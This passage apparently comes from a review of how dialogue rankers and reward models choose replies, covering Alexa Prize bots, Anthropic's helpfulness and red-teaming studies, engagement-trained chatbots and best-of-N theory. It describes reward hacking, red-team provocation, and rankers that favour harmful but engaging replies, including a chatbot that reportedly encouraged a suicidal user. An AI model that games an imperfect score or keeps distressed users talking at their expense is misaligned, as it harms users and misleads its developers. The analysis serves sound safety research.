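Choosing at random would score roughly 0.39, judging by the average number of candidates and accepted replies. BERT-Ranker therefore learned rather little from random distractors about choosing between real candidates. In one example, a user had just named the Arctic Monkeys as a favourite band. The ranker trained on random distractors chose a reply that repeated this and asked for the user's favourite artist. The version trained on rejected replies chose one that asked for a favourite rock song.

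The difference between 0.532 and 0.659 overstates the benefit of human-verified distractors, because the better ranker was also trained on more accepted replies. When both rankers are trained on one accepted reply per turn, they score 0.532 and 0.628. The 0.628 is an average over five random samples of the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the further gain of 0.031 from using all the accepted replies is uncertain.

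The architecture mattered much less than the training data. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested DialogRPT, a family of rankers trained on Reddit users' reactions, and BERT-FP, a BERT model trained further on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. As published, they scored 0.481 and 0.486. After training on Amazon's data, in which people had labelled the system's own candidate replies, they scored 0.647 and 0.657, almost the same as BERT-Ranker.

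The rewritten replies in the table come from the first method of Gupta and colleagues, which helped far more in their own tests than in Amazon's. Their tests used wrong replies that people had written or that researchers had copied from the conversation, while Amazon's used the output of its generators. Artificial errors, or distractors, may not resemble the errors that generators make. Beyond a certain number of distractors, performance fell, possibly because more of them were acceptable replies. Hedayatnia and colleagues caution that artificial distractors might do better with a more varied set of neural generators.

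Training on verified distractors also teaches the ranker only the distinction that the annotators made. If Amazon's annotators had accepted candidate A as relevant and consistent, training would have raised its score.

### DialogRPT, Athena-RR and NAM

DialogRPT learned from hundreds of millions of Reddit threads, without annotators. Each version compares pairs of replies and predicts a different outcome, such as which reply got more upvotes, more direct answers or a longer discussion underneath. DialogRPT is essentially a reward model whose preferences come from Reddit users.

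In *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023) tested DialogRPT on Athena, a socialbot from the University of California, Santa Cruz. Athena had many generators for each subject, so most of its candidate replies were on topic. They and their colleagues labelled the candidates for 2,094 turns, with one annotator per turn, and trained a BERT model, Athena-RR, on this data.

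Athena-RR took as input four turns of conversation, along with markers for the current topic, the previous topic and the generator that produced each candidate. With the generator marker, it could learn from the labels to favor some generators over others. HokieBot's developers later made this kind of adjustment by hand.

On 89 test turns, Athena-RR chose a preferred reply 70.79 percent of the time. Athena's old hand-written rules, which mainly favored staying on topic, did so 56.18 percent of the time. The best version of DialogRPT, a ranker trained on Reddit data, used the length of discussions as its training signal and scored 47.19 percent, although the paper's introduction gives 50.56. The version trained on upvotes scored 29.21 percent. With so few turns, the true figure for Athena-RR could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 80 percent, but its lead over the DialogRPT versions is large.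 Harrison and colleagues suggest that the number of replies a Reddit comment gets may reflect people's opinions more than the comment's quality.

Another method, FED, uses a language model to estimate how likely a user is to respond with a phrase such as "Tell me more!" or "That's really boring." On Athena's data, the replies people preferred had significantly lower FED scores for being interesting and engaging than the others, so developers cannot assume that a score measures what its name suggests.

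Harrison and colleagues also ran a live comparison on 6,358 conversations. Conversations with Athena-RR averaged a rating of 3.77 and a length of 24.77 turns, compared with 3.64 and 15.02 turns with the rules. Both systems ran over the same period, so this is better evidence than Viola's week-to-week change. But the Athena-RR group included only conversations in which Athena-RR had chosen at least one reply. Longer conversations offer more opportunities for that, so this selection may have exaggerated the difference in length.

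For the 2023 bot NAM, described in *From Hybrid Dialogers to Neural Responders*, Lins, Reddy and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology removed the rules that decided which generators should run and relied on ranking to choose among their replies. They started with Amazon's default BERT ranker but found its results unsatisfactory in around 30 percent of cases, so they experimented with DialogRPT. They describe the result as an "ensembled ranker" but do not explain how they combined the two models, and they report no accuracy for either. DialogRPT did poorly without further training in both Amazon's and Athena's tests, so it is unclear whether adding it improved NAM's choices.

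### Reward models as rankers in 2026

These dialogue rankers are now mostly of historical interest. According to Liu and colleagues, developers in 2026 usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and training the whole model on pairs of replies. The underlying model can be far larger than those in the socialbots. The smallest version of GPT-2 summarises a prompt and reply in 768 numbers, while LLaMA 70B uses 8,192.

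Some developers train a language model on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Its mathematics still implies a score for each reply:

r(x, y) = τ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

Here π(y | x) is the probability the trained model gives the reply, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model gave it before this training, and τ is a constant. The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cannot change their order. In principle, a DPO-trained model can therefore rank candidates too.

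Preference pairs apply the lesson of Viola's inline training, because both replies answer the same prompt. The losing reply is therefore always a distractor for that conversation, though it may be an easy one. Liu and colleagues show that a pair is most informative when the model is unsure which reply people would prefer and the two replies differ clearly in the features the model uses. For a given difference in features, the information is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the predicted chance that the first reply wins, so a pair at 50 percent is about 25 times as informative as one at 99 percent. A good reward model would therefore learn very little about politely worded prejudice from a thousand comparisons between an octopus fact and a sensible answer.

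A preference can also combine several judgements in one number. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label does not record how much accuracy, caution or length contributed to that choice, so a reward model has to infer it from other pairs. The same applies when annotators reject an offensive reply that is also badly written.

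The standard Bradley-Terry model also assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences. Liu and colleagues describe extensions in which some annotators are more reliable than others or in which rewards differ between groups. Without such an extension, the system's choices can fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. If 70 percent of annotators prefer candidate A to candidate D, a well-fitted reward model scores A higher, and a system choosing between the two returns A every time.

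The most direct way to evaluate a reward model is to count how often it gives the higher score to the reply people preferred, using pairs that were not in its training data. High accuracy on pairs can overstate how well the model picks the best reply from a larger pool. If a model scores the best reply above any one rival 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it puts that reply first among seven candidates only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). In practice the mistakes are probably related, so the true figure could be higher, but developers need to test whole pools to find out. Liu and colleagues note that evaluations of language models also use paired comparisons, for example in "arenas" where people compare two models' answers. Those comparisons evaluate the finished model rather than its ranker.

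In either kind of test, a ranker can have a high average score and still choose harmful replies. If 2 percent of the test pairs contain a harmful reply that is friendlier or more fluent than the safe one, a ranker that gets every such pair wrong can still score 98 percent. To detect this failure, testers need to collect pairs like candidates A and D and report those results separately. The published accuracy figures for Viola, Amazon's rankers and Athena-RR do not separate harmful choices from merely unsuitable ones.

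## Whether "good" and "bad" labels keep harmful replies out

Viola's accuracy figures do not distinguish harmful choices from dull ones because its annotators had only two labels. Cho and colleagues selected 965 conversations, with 8,357 bot turns, and kept 60,281 candidate replies from them. Annotators read the conversation up to each turn and marked candidates "good" or "bad", skipping 942 they were unsure about. They marked 52 percent of the rest good, and could mark every candidate in a turn bad.

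Annotators judged whether each reply was suitable for a "friendly and unbiased socialbot" to say at that point in the conversation. This standard covers some harmful replies, though it doesn't mention harm. Candidate B, the insult, is unfriendly. Candidate A, the polite agreement that immigrants are lazy, is friendly but biased, so an annotator has to decide which matters more. The team designed the interface for speed, with a key for each label. Their description of the dataset doesn't report how often annotators agreed.

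Annotators also had to assume that every reply was factually correct. The poly-encoder had no source of facts to check replies against, so Cho and colleagues left accuracy to the generators and other safeguards. That is reasonable for the ranker, but it means the labels can miss replies that are harmful mainly because they are false. An annotator following the rule would have had to treat "You can safely double the dose" as true. Viola had prepared answers for users who asked for medical advice, but a generator can make a false health claim when no one has asked for advice.

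The claim that such labels can "indirectly steer" the ranker comes from the paper's abstract, and the same sentence lists filters that the team also added. The claim refers to "problematic" replies, and the paper also uses that word for faults such as repetition. It may mean only that the labels make bad replies less frequent overall. Showing that they make harmful replies less frequent would take separate evidence.

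### How one label affects other replies

Cho and colleagues suggest that a ranker trained on rejected replies can give lower scores to those replies "or others like them". The poly-encoder's formula shows how this could happen.

Take a training example in which candidate D, the mild disagreement, is the good reply and candidate A is the only distractor. The ranker scores each reply as u·v, where u represents the conversation and v the reply. To keep the calculation short, suppose that training adjusts only u. One training step then adds η p_A (v_D − v_A) to u, where η is the step size and p_A is A's share of the softmax over the two scores. If a later conversation has the same u, the score of a new reply with vector v′ changes by

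Δs′ = η p_A (v_D·v′ − v_A·v′).

The new reply's score falls if the reply resembles A more than it resembles D. With η = 0.1, p_A = 0.6, v_A·v′ = 0.9 and v_D·v′ = 0.4, it falls by 0.03, and the drops from many similar examples add up. The new reply might be "You've got a point, people on benefits just don't want to work." Its score falls even though no annotator has seen it and no label contains the word "harmful".

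But the formula applies to any kind of resemblance, so the score of "You've got a point, pizza is the best food" might fall too, because both it and A agree with the user. Other training turns, in which annotators marked friendly agreement good, raise both scores again. The outcome depends on whether the network represents prejudice separately from agreement, and on how many examples of each it has seen. If annotators marked agreement good in a thousand turns and agreement with prejudice bad in ten, a ranker that does not separate the two will learn to agree.

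### Fewer bad choices, of an unknown kind

Inline training led to 149 bad choices on Viola's 488 test turns (31 percent), compared with about 220 (45 percent) for random choice. This is good evidence for the weaker version of the claim.

Cho and colleagues report no rate of harmful replies, before or after training, so the published figure is little evidence that the labels keep harmful replies out. Suppose that random choice would have produced 5 harmful replies and 215 that were merely unsuitable. A ranker that doubled the harmful replies to 10 could still reach the published figure by cutting the others to 139.

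Counting harmful replies separately would not have settled the question, because the test was too small. Even if the ranker had chosen no harmful replies in 488 turns, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as 0.6 percent. For a bot with 20,000 turns a day, that is about 120 harmful replies a day. To show reliably that a ranker had cut the rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a team would need about 4,700 turns for each of the two systems it compared.

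The team kept its offensiveness filter, even though one of its design principles was to improve the training data and then remove any extra component that had become redundant. This is further evidence that the ranker was insufficient, but it is weak because Amazon's rules gave every team a reason to be cautious.

### What was missing from the training data

The training data probably contained few of the worst replies, because annotators appear to have labelled only candidates that had passed Viola's checks. Cho and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but it is the most natural reading of their phrase "all filtered candidate responses".

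Suppose that 1 percent of the raw candidates were offensive and that Detoxify removed 90 percent of those. Only about 60 of the 60,281 annotated candidates would then have been offensive. Those few would have been useful, since they are the kind that gets past the filter. But the ranker would have been trained on few blunt insults, so the team could not count on it to reject them if the filter failed.

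The most provocative conversations were probably rare as well, because Viola skipped the ranker after plainly offensive remarks and so left no pool of candidate replies to annotate. Politely worded provocations, such as the remark about immigrants, would still have reached the ranker.

The inline training format removed more examples because each example needed a good reply. A harmful reply could therefore appear in five examples if its turn had five good candidates, but in none if its turn had no good candidates. Generators tend to fail in the same difficult contexts, so this format leaves out harmful replies where they are most likely to occur.

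### Labels for helpfulness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested more directly whether labels for one quality carry over to another. They asked paid workers to converse with language models that offered two replies at each turn. In one task, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The core dataset had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

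The researchers found that a reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons did "much worse than chance" on the other kind. A reward model trained on helpfulness picked the less harmful reply much less than half the time, so it usually preferred the reply that workers had judged more harmful. This is probably because, when someone asks for help with something harmful, the more helpful answer is the more dangerous one.

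Viola's annotators instead judged whether a remark suited a friendly, unbiased bot, which is closer to judging harmlessness than rating how well a reply completes a task is. But candidate A gives the user what he asked for, and a ranker trained on pleasant conversation could score it highly for the same reason. Quality labels can therefore lead a ranker to favour harmful replies in provocative contexts, unless annotators see such contexts and mark those replies down.

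Training on both kinds of comparison largely solved the problem. The mixed reward models learned to score helpful replies higher for ordinary requests and polite refusals higher for harmful ones. Larger models did better at both and were less sensitive to the proportions in the mix. Language models trained against these reward models were also far harder to provoke into harmful replies than those trained only for helpfulness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the same company, describes the models trained on both kinds of label as significantly more harmless.

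Labels may not capture the quality that annotators are asked to judge. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. On a separate set of test pairs, a reward model scored the better reply higher 86 percent of the time. In its three most confident mistakes, it scored a well-written but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. A label for harm would likewise miss any harm that annotators didn't notice.

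### Ranking replies by harm

Anthropic's researchers also tested a ranker trained partly on judgements of harm. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 paid US workers try to make four kinds of system behave badly. The workers didn't know which system they were talking to. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers also used a reward model to score the harmlessness of every reply and recorded the worst score in each conversation.

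The ranked system drew 16 replies from a language model, scored them with the reward model and showed the worker the two it scored least harmful. The worker then chose the more harmful of the two. This is a slightly harsher test than ordinary best-of-16, where the user sees only the top-ranked reply. The reward model was trained to judge harm using workers' comparisons of replies from the 52-billion-parameter version of the same language model. At that size, then, it had been trained on failures of the same model whose replies it ranked, as Viola's ranker had.

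The other system with a trained safeguard used reinforcement learning. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the language model so that its replies scored higher with the reward model, and the adjusted model replied without ranking candidates. They built each system in three sizes: 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| System | Safeguard | Workers' ratings of their own success | Harmlessness scores |
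|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, only one sample conversation to imitate | Baseline | No improvement with size |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No clear difference from plain | Little difference from plain |
| Ranked | Least harmful 2 of 16 replies | Hardest to provoke at every size | High at every size, but no improvement with size |
| Reinforcement learning | Training to raise the reward model's scores | No clear trend with size | Improved with size and matched the ranked system at 52 billion parameters |

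Workers' ratings are stronger evidence for ranking than the harmlessness scores. The scores are partly circular, because the same kind of reward model that produced them also chose the ranked system's replies and trained the reinforcement-learning system. Reinforcement learning improves with model size only on those scores.

Ganguli and colleagues also observed that the ranked system often avoided harm by being evasive, as Candidate C does when it changes the subject to films. That reply is acceptable after a remark about immigrants, but a system that changes the subject whenever a conversation becomes difficult is little help to someone with a serious question about immigration. The researchers reduced this problem by also training the reward model on helpfulness, but did not eliminate it.

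The way Bai and colleagues collected harm labels may have contributed. In the red-teaming task, the conversation continued from the reply the worker had judged more harmful, so it tended to get worse. They chose this method to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but thought it was probably poor at teaching good behaviour. The data contained many bad replies to hostile remarks but fewer good ones. They recommend that others continue the conversation from the reply the worker judges better.

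Both trained safeguards still let many harmful replies through. Across all the systems, workers considered about 35 percent of their attempts successful. In a sample of conversations with the 52-billion-parameter prompted and reinforcement-learning systems, attempts to elicit unethical but non-violent behaviour, such as lying or cheating, succeeded often compared with the other most common types of attempt. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that such harm may be subtler, and subtlety also makes candidate A hard to catch.

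People disagreed about which attempts had succeeded. Three reviewers each rated 1,000 of the conversations again. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 on the five-point scale when the researchers included the original worker's rating. It was 0.49 after they reduced the scale to success or failure. If raters called 35 percent of attempts successful, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed about 77 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent by chance. The reviewers did not rate conversations with the ranked system, so the evidence for its advantage comes from the original workers' ratings and the reward model.

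The study also did not include a ranker trained only on general labels such as "good" and "bad". The study is good evidence that ranking works when the labels concern harm and come from provocative conversations, but it remains unknown how much of the benefit Viola's labels would have produced.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compared several ways of training language models to be helpful and harmless. The paper's own method learns the two qualities separately and then combines them. Models trained this way were more helpful than models trained by reinforcement learning, refused fewer requests, and were about equally harmless. The paper hypothesises that the extra refusals came from over-optimisation, meaning that reinforcement learning raised the harmlessness score by making answers overly cautious. These experiments changed the generator, so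 they are only indirect evidence of what a ranker trained on similar labels would do.

### Labels taken from users

Annotation is expensive, and socialbot teams already had ratings from thousands of users. According to *Conversational AI* (2018), an overview of the first Alexa Prize, some teams trained their rankers on these ratings. One was the Heriot-Watt University team that built the bot Alana.

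*An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest way to label replies, which is to use the user's rating of the whole conversation. Every reply in a conversation rated 4 or 5 stars became a good example, and every reply in one rated 1 or 2 stars became a bad example. A harmful reply therefore counted as good if the user enjoyed the rest of the conversation, and sensible replies in frustrating conversations counted as bad. These errors may average out over many conversations, but not if harmful replies tend to occur in conversations that users enjoy.

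The trained ranker scored barely higher than one with hand-set weights, averaging 3.28 stars over 272 conversations compared with 3.26 over 191. A difference of 0.02 stars in samples this small could easily be chance, though Papaioannou and colleagues took it as a sign that user feedback could improve the system.

Fewer than half of users left a rating, so Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, also used conversation length, which is available for every conversation. They trained a neural ranker to favour replies from long conversations over replies from short ones. In the test, the ranker had to score a reply that a user had followed with praise, such as "you're funny", above a random reply. With equal amounts of training data, a ranker trained on ratings chose correctly 84.7 percent of the time and one trained on length 82.4 percent. With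 more data, the ranker trained on length reached 87 percent.

Conversation length had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of turns containing praise, but also one of 0.49 with the number containing negative feedback. Both correlations are partly unavoidable, because longer conversations give users more turns in which to praise or complain. Using length as the measure of quality therefore partly favors conversations in which users complained a lot. Shalyminov and colleagues removed extremely long conversations, some of which consisted of users repeating themselves, but they did not measure harm. Alana left profanity and requests for medical, legal or financial advice to rule-based bots. Shalyminov and colleagues' test could count a harmful reply as good, because a user who gets a bot to say something offensive may well tell it that it is funny.

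Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, used similar signals on a much larger scale. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe best-of-4 sampling from a six-billion-parameter language model. In one version, they trained the reward model to predict whether the user would send at least two more messages. A conversation with 20 replies then gives 18 good labels and 2 bad ones, whatever the replies contained.

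Under this rule, a reply that persuades a user in distress to stop chatting and phone a helpline gets a bad label, while a reply that deepens the distress and keeps the user talking gets a good one.

Another signal was a request from Chai's users to regenerate a reply, which is a complaint about that particular reply. Selecting replies that users were unlikely to regenerate lengthened conversations by only 3.6 percent but raised the share of users still active after 30 days by 24.7 percent. Combining this signal with the prediction that the conversation would continue raised that share by 30.3 percent. Irvine and colleagues also tried star ratings of individual replies. Training a ranker to avoid one- and two-star replies lengthened conversations by 9.8 percent, while training one to find four-star replies lengthened them by only 1.2 percent, within the margin of error. The researchers do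 not report whether any of these rankers changed the rate of harmful replies.

Signals from users can discourage harm when the user objects to it. Someone who gets an insult may leave, ask for another reply or give one star. These signals work less well with users who want a harmful reply. Suppose people who bait a bot carry on after 95 percent of harmful replies but only 60 percent of deflections. A ranker that predicts this accurately will choose harmful replies for those people, even if such replies drive everyone else away, because it can detect baiting from the conversation. Reddit upvotes, which were used to train one version of DialogRPT, have a similar weakness if the readers who vote enjoy offensive replies.

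### Documented cases

Alexa Prize bots have said harmful things to real users. In *'Kill your foster parents'*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a bot had said this to a customer. An investigation found that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context. Heriot-Watt's team found that its bot became nasty when they trained it on Reddit comments. The team added safeguards, but the bot still recited an encyclopedia entry on masturbation to a user.

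Dastin traces these failures to the source material and does not mention a ranker. In the version of Alana that Papaioannou and colleagues describe, several components had priority over the ranker, and the system used any reply they produced without comparing it with others. A bot with a trained ranker can therefore say something harmful that the ranker never scored.

A much more serious case involved Eliza, one of Chai's chatbots. The Markup's *in ai we dont trust* (2023) recounts that a man died by suicide after talking to it for six weeks. The Belgian newspaper La Libre reviewed the chat logs and reported that the bot had encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His widow said he would still be alive without those conversations.

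The AI Incident Database includes a news report in which a Chai co-founder said that the company itself had optimised its model to be "more emotional, fun and engaging". The company also added a message with crisis information to conversations about unsafe subjects. The case is a reason to worry about systems optimised for engagement, but these accounts don't establish that ranking selected the replies in question. They also don't show what other candidates were available, so we can't tell whether a ranker scored a harmful reply above a safe one.

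### What an annotation scheme needs

A ranker needs many harmful examples to learn from, and collecting them from ordinary conversations is slow. If one candidate in a thousand is harmful, annotators must read a million candidates to find a thousand harmful ones, more than 16 times as many as Viola's annotators labelled. Red teaming is much faster. At the 35 percent success rate that Ganguli and colleagues recorded, about 2,900 conversations would contain a thousand successful attacks, though models that resist attacks more often would require more conversations.

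The examples should come from provocative conversations and include good replies as well as harmful ones. Otherwise the ranker may learn only that changing the subject is safe. Viola's format discards a turn when every candidate is bad, but annotators can still say which candidate is less harmful, and a reward model can learn from that comparison. Someone can also write a better reply.

Cho and colleagues proposed something similar for Viola. They wanted to find conversations that had gone wrong and add better replies, written by people or by a language model. They planned to look for repetition, very short or incomprehensible remarks, and signs of confusion or dissatisfaction. These signs could all be absent when the bot agrees with a user's prejudice and the user is delighted, so a team concerned about harm would also have to search for hostile or leading remarks.

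Harm also needs its own label. The developers of Google's dialogue model LaMDA, for example, collected separate safety ratings. In Viola's interface, a third key for "bad and harmful" would have been enough. The team could then have counted harmful choices, given those examples more weight in training, and checked whether the ranker was rejecting candidate A for its prejudice or only candidate E, the fact about octopuses, for being off topic.

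People disagree about harm, so several annotators should judge each difficult reply, and their backgrounds matter. About 80 percent of the attempts in Ganguli and colleagues' study came from roughly 50 workers. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 described themselves as white and none was under 25. A remark that a small group of annotators considers harmless may offend the people it describes, and a ranker trained on that group's labels would learn to accept it.

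## How the final choice is made, and what more candidates do to the risk

Viola and best-of-N sampling both send the candidate with the highest score, so the same pool in the same conversation always leads to the same reply. Every ranker makes mistakes, and across many conversations a harmful reply will sometimes get the top score. How often this happens depends on the ranker and on how many of the candidates are harmful.

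### The odds with seven candidates

A simple model gives each candidate a selection weight. The chance that the system sends a particular reply is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights in the pool. Suppose that every acceptable reply has a weight of 1 and every harmful one a weight of 0.1. "Acceptable" here only means harmless, so the fact about octopuses counts. If k of the seven candidates are harmful, the chance of a harmful reply is

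P = 0.1k / (0.1k + 7 − k).

| Harmful candidates (k) | Risk with this ranker (%) | Risk when choosing at random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 71.4 |
| 6 | 37.5 | 85.7 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 |

With one harmful candidate, the ranker cuts the risk almost ninefold. With six, it cuts the risk by little more than half.

The invented pool contains three harmful replies (the polite agreement A, the insult B and the dinner-table agreement G), so the model gives a risk of 7 percent if the ranker marks down all three equally. If the ranker scores A the same as an acceptable reply, A's weight is 1 and the risk rises to 1.2/5.2, or 23 percent. If it scores A so highly that A's weight is 3, the risk is 44 percent, slightly worse than choosing at random.

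The formula is exact under the assumption that each score is the reply's underlying score plus an independent error from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the high side. A reply's weight is then the exponential of its underlying score, and a weight of one tenth corresponds to a gap of about 2.3 points (the natural logarithm of 10). Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, make the same assumption about human annotators' choices, but caution that it fits badly when the alternatives are correlated.

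Candidates from the same generator are often similar. Suppose a pool holds one harmful reply and six acceptable ones, but the six are near-copies that share a single scoring error. Together they have only one chance to beat the harmful reply, so the risk of choosing it is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1 percent, instead of the 1.6 percent it would be if their errors were independent.

The odds also show how much a better ranker can reduce the risk. In the earlier example with hard contexts, choosing at random would send a harmful reply on 1.89 percent of turns. A ranker with the weights above lowers this to about 0.76 percent. A much better one, which gives harmful replies a weight of 0.01, lowers it only to 0.51 percent, because every candidate is harmful on 0.48 percent of turns.

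### How the choice shifts as N grows

In best-of-N sampling, the developer decides how many replies to draw. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out how this number changes what the system says. If no two replies get the same score, the chance that the system sends reply y to prompt x is

π_N(y | x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

F(y) is the chance that a fresh draw from the generator scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term, F(y)^N, is the chance that none of the N draws scores higher than y. The second, F⁻(y)^N, is the chance that they all score lower. Subtracting it leaves the chance that y is the best of the draws.

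The formula implies that the system quickly moves towards replies the reward model scores highly. The chance that the chosen reply comes from the top tenth of the generator's output, as ranked by the reward model, is 1 − 0.9^N, or 34 percent for four draws and 81 percent for sixteen. Most of the improvement comes early. Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen reply beats a fresh draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80 percent for four draws, 94 percent for sixteen and 98.5 percent for sixty-four.

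Researchers measure how far the system has moved from its generator with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the replies the system sends, of log[π_N(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where π_ref is the generator and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two behave identically. A small value suggests that the system has kept most of the generator's abilities. For best-of-N,

divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

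The limit is 0.64 for four draws, 1.84 for sixteen and 5.91 for a thousand, so it grows slowly.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper limit on the divergence, though many earlier papers had given it as exact. In their counterexample, a generator produces a good and a bad answer equally often. With N draws, the system sends the bad answer only if every draw is bad, which happens with probability 1/2^N. Even if the system always sent the good answer, the true divergence would be only log 2, or about 0.69. The formula, however, grows without limit as N increases. It is nearly exact when the generator seldom produces the same reply twice, as with long answers.

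A small divergence limits the overall change in behaviour, but one particular reply can still become much more common. The number of draws limits that increase. The system can send a reply only if the generator has drawn it, so N draws can make any reply at most N times as likely as a single draw would. If a generator produces a dangerous instruction once in 10,000 replies, best-of-16 will send it at most 16 times in 10,000. The rate gets that high only if the reward model gives the instruction the highest score nearly every time it appears.

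### Over-optimisation

This can happen when a reward model fails to recognize some harmful replies. Suppose a generator answers the remark about immigrants with the insult B in 20 percent of draws, the polite agreement A in 1 percent and something acceptable in the rest. The reward model gives B the lowest score but gives A the highest, because A is warm and fluent. With N candidates, the chance of sending B is 0.2^N and the chance of sending A is 1 − 0.99^N.

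| Draws (N) | Insult B (%) | Polite agreement A (%) | Any harmful reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 16 | under 0.1 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 64 | under 0.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 |

As the number of draws increases, the system almost stops choosing harmful replies that the reward model recognises as harmful, but it chooses the ones that the model overrates much more often. In this example, three draws are safest, and with sixty-four the system is more than twice as harmful as the generator on its own. The reward model's scores would not reveal the problem, because the average score of the chosen reply rises with every extra draw.

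Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that the score rises while true quality falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had published scaling laws for it by 2023, and several other groups have since reported it in best-of-N sampling.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured the effect of increasing the number of candidates, N, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check as right or wrong. They used a general-purpose reward model to choose among answers from several different generators. As N grew, accuracy first improved and then declined, even though the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to errors among the highest-scoring replies. A reward model can be accurate on typical replies and still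 badly overrate a few unusual ones, and a large N makes it likely that the pool contains one of them.

The experiment measured wrong answers to arithmetic problems, so it doesn't give a rate for harmful replies. Ganguli and colleagues measured harm in their red-teaming comparison, but only at N = 16, so their results can't show whether a larger or smaller pool of candidates would have been safer.

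### The dispute over whether best-of-N is optimal

Theorists disagree about how serious this weakness is. Huang and colleagues assume that every reply has a true reward, which nobody can observe directly and which the reward model estimates with some error. They measure the error as ε², the average squared difference between estimated and true reward over the generator's replies. They compare the true reward a method achieves with what some better system π* achieves.

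The result depends on coverage, which describes how readily the generator produces the replies that the better system would give. Huang and colleagues define it as

C = the average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the replies y of π*.

If the better system always gives one particular reply, and the generator produces it in one draw out of a hundred, C is 100. A high C means poor coverage. For any selection method, there is provably some situation in which its average true reward falls short of the better system's by at least ¼√(C·ε²). With C = 100 and a typical error ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.25. A cleverer selection rule can't avoid this, because it would still lack the necessary information.

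Best-of-N can match this limit if the developer tunes N and the better system doesn't make any single reply much more likely than the generator does. When coverage is good only on average, which Huang and colleagues consider more realistic, best-of-N can fall short of the limit. In either case, its performance declines once N passes a critical size.

A proposed alternative algorithm also draws many replies but relies less on high scores for replies that the generator rarely produces. It achieves the smallest possible shortfall, and drawing more replies beyond a certain point does not make its results worse. On GSM8K, its accuracy did not decline as N grew.

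Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. Adam Block co-wrote both papers. The new paper measures a system by its win-rate, the share of comparisons in which its reply is truly better than a fresh draw from the generator, with ties counting half. It also measures the reward model's error differently, as the rate ε at which the model is wrong about which of two ordinary replies is better.

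Under these definitions, the shortfall of best-of-N has an upper bound with two parts. The first is proportional to N·ε·log(1/ε) and grows with N because more draws create more chances to choose a reply that the reward model has scored wrongly. The second reflects how often N draws are too few to find replies as good as the better system's, and it shrinks as N grows. A well-chosen N balances the two. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method that only draws and scores replies can do substantially better in every situation, so tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

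The two results are compatible because a rare but seriously harmful reply lowers average reward much more than win-rate. Suppose an ordinary reply is worth 1 point, a good one 2 points and a seriously harmful one −500. One system always gives good replies. A second does so 99 percent of the time and otherwise gives the harmful one. Against ordinary replies, the first wins 100 percent of comparisons and the second 99 percent, but their average rewards are 2 and −3.02. The earlier proofs rely on errors concentrated in a few rare replies, and Sriraman and Block likewise point out that such errors barely change the win-rate.

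They argue that win-rate is often the better measure, since people train and evaluate most reward models with comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical reward. That is reasonable for conversation quality but much less reassuring for harm, because one reply that encourages a suicidal user can matter more than thousands of slightly duller ones. For a developer worried about such replies, the average-reward result is more relevant.

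When each reply is simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and tuned best-of-N is optimal in both analyses. At least in theory, this applies to a developer who treats all harm as equally bad. But tuning N requires some knowledge of the reward model's true error, which the developer can get only by measuring harm independently of the reward model.

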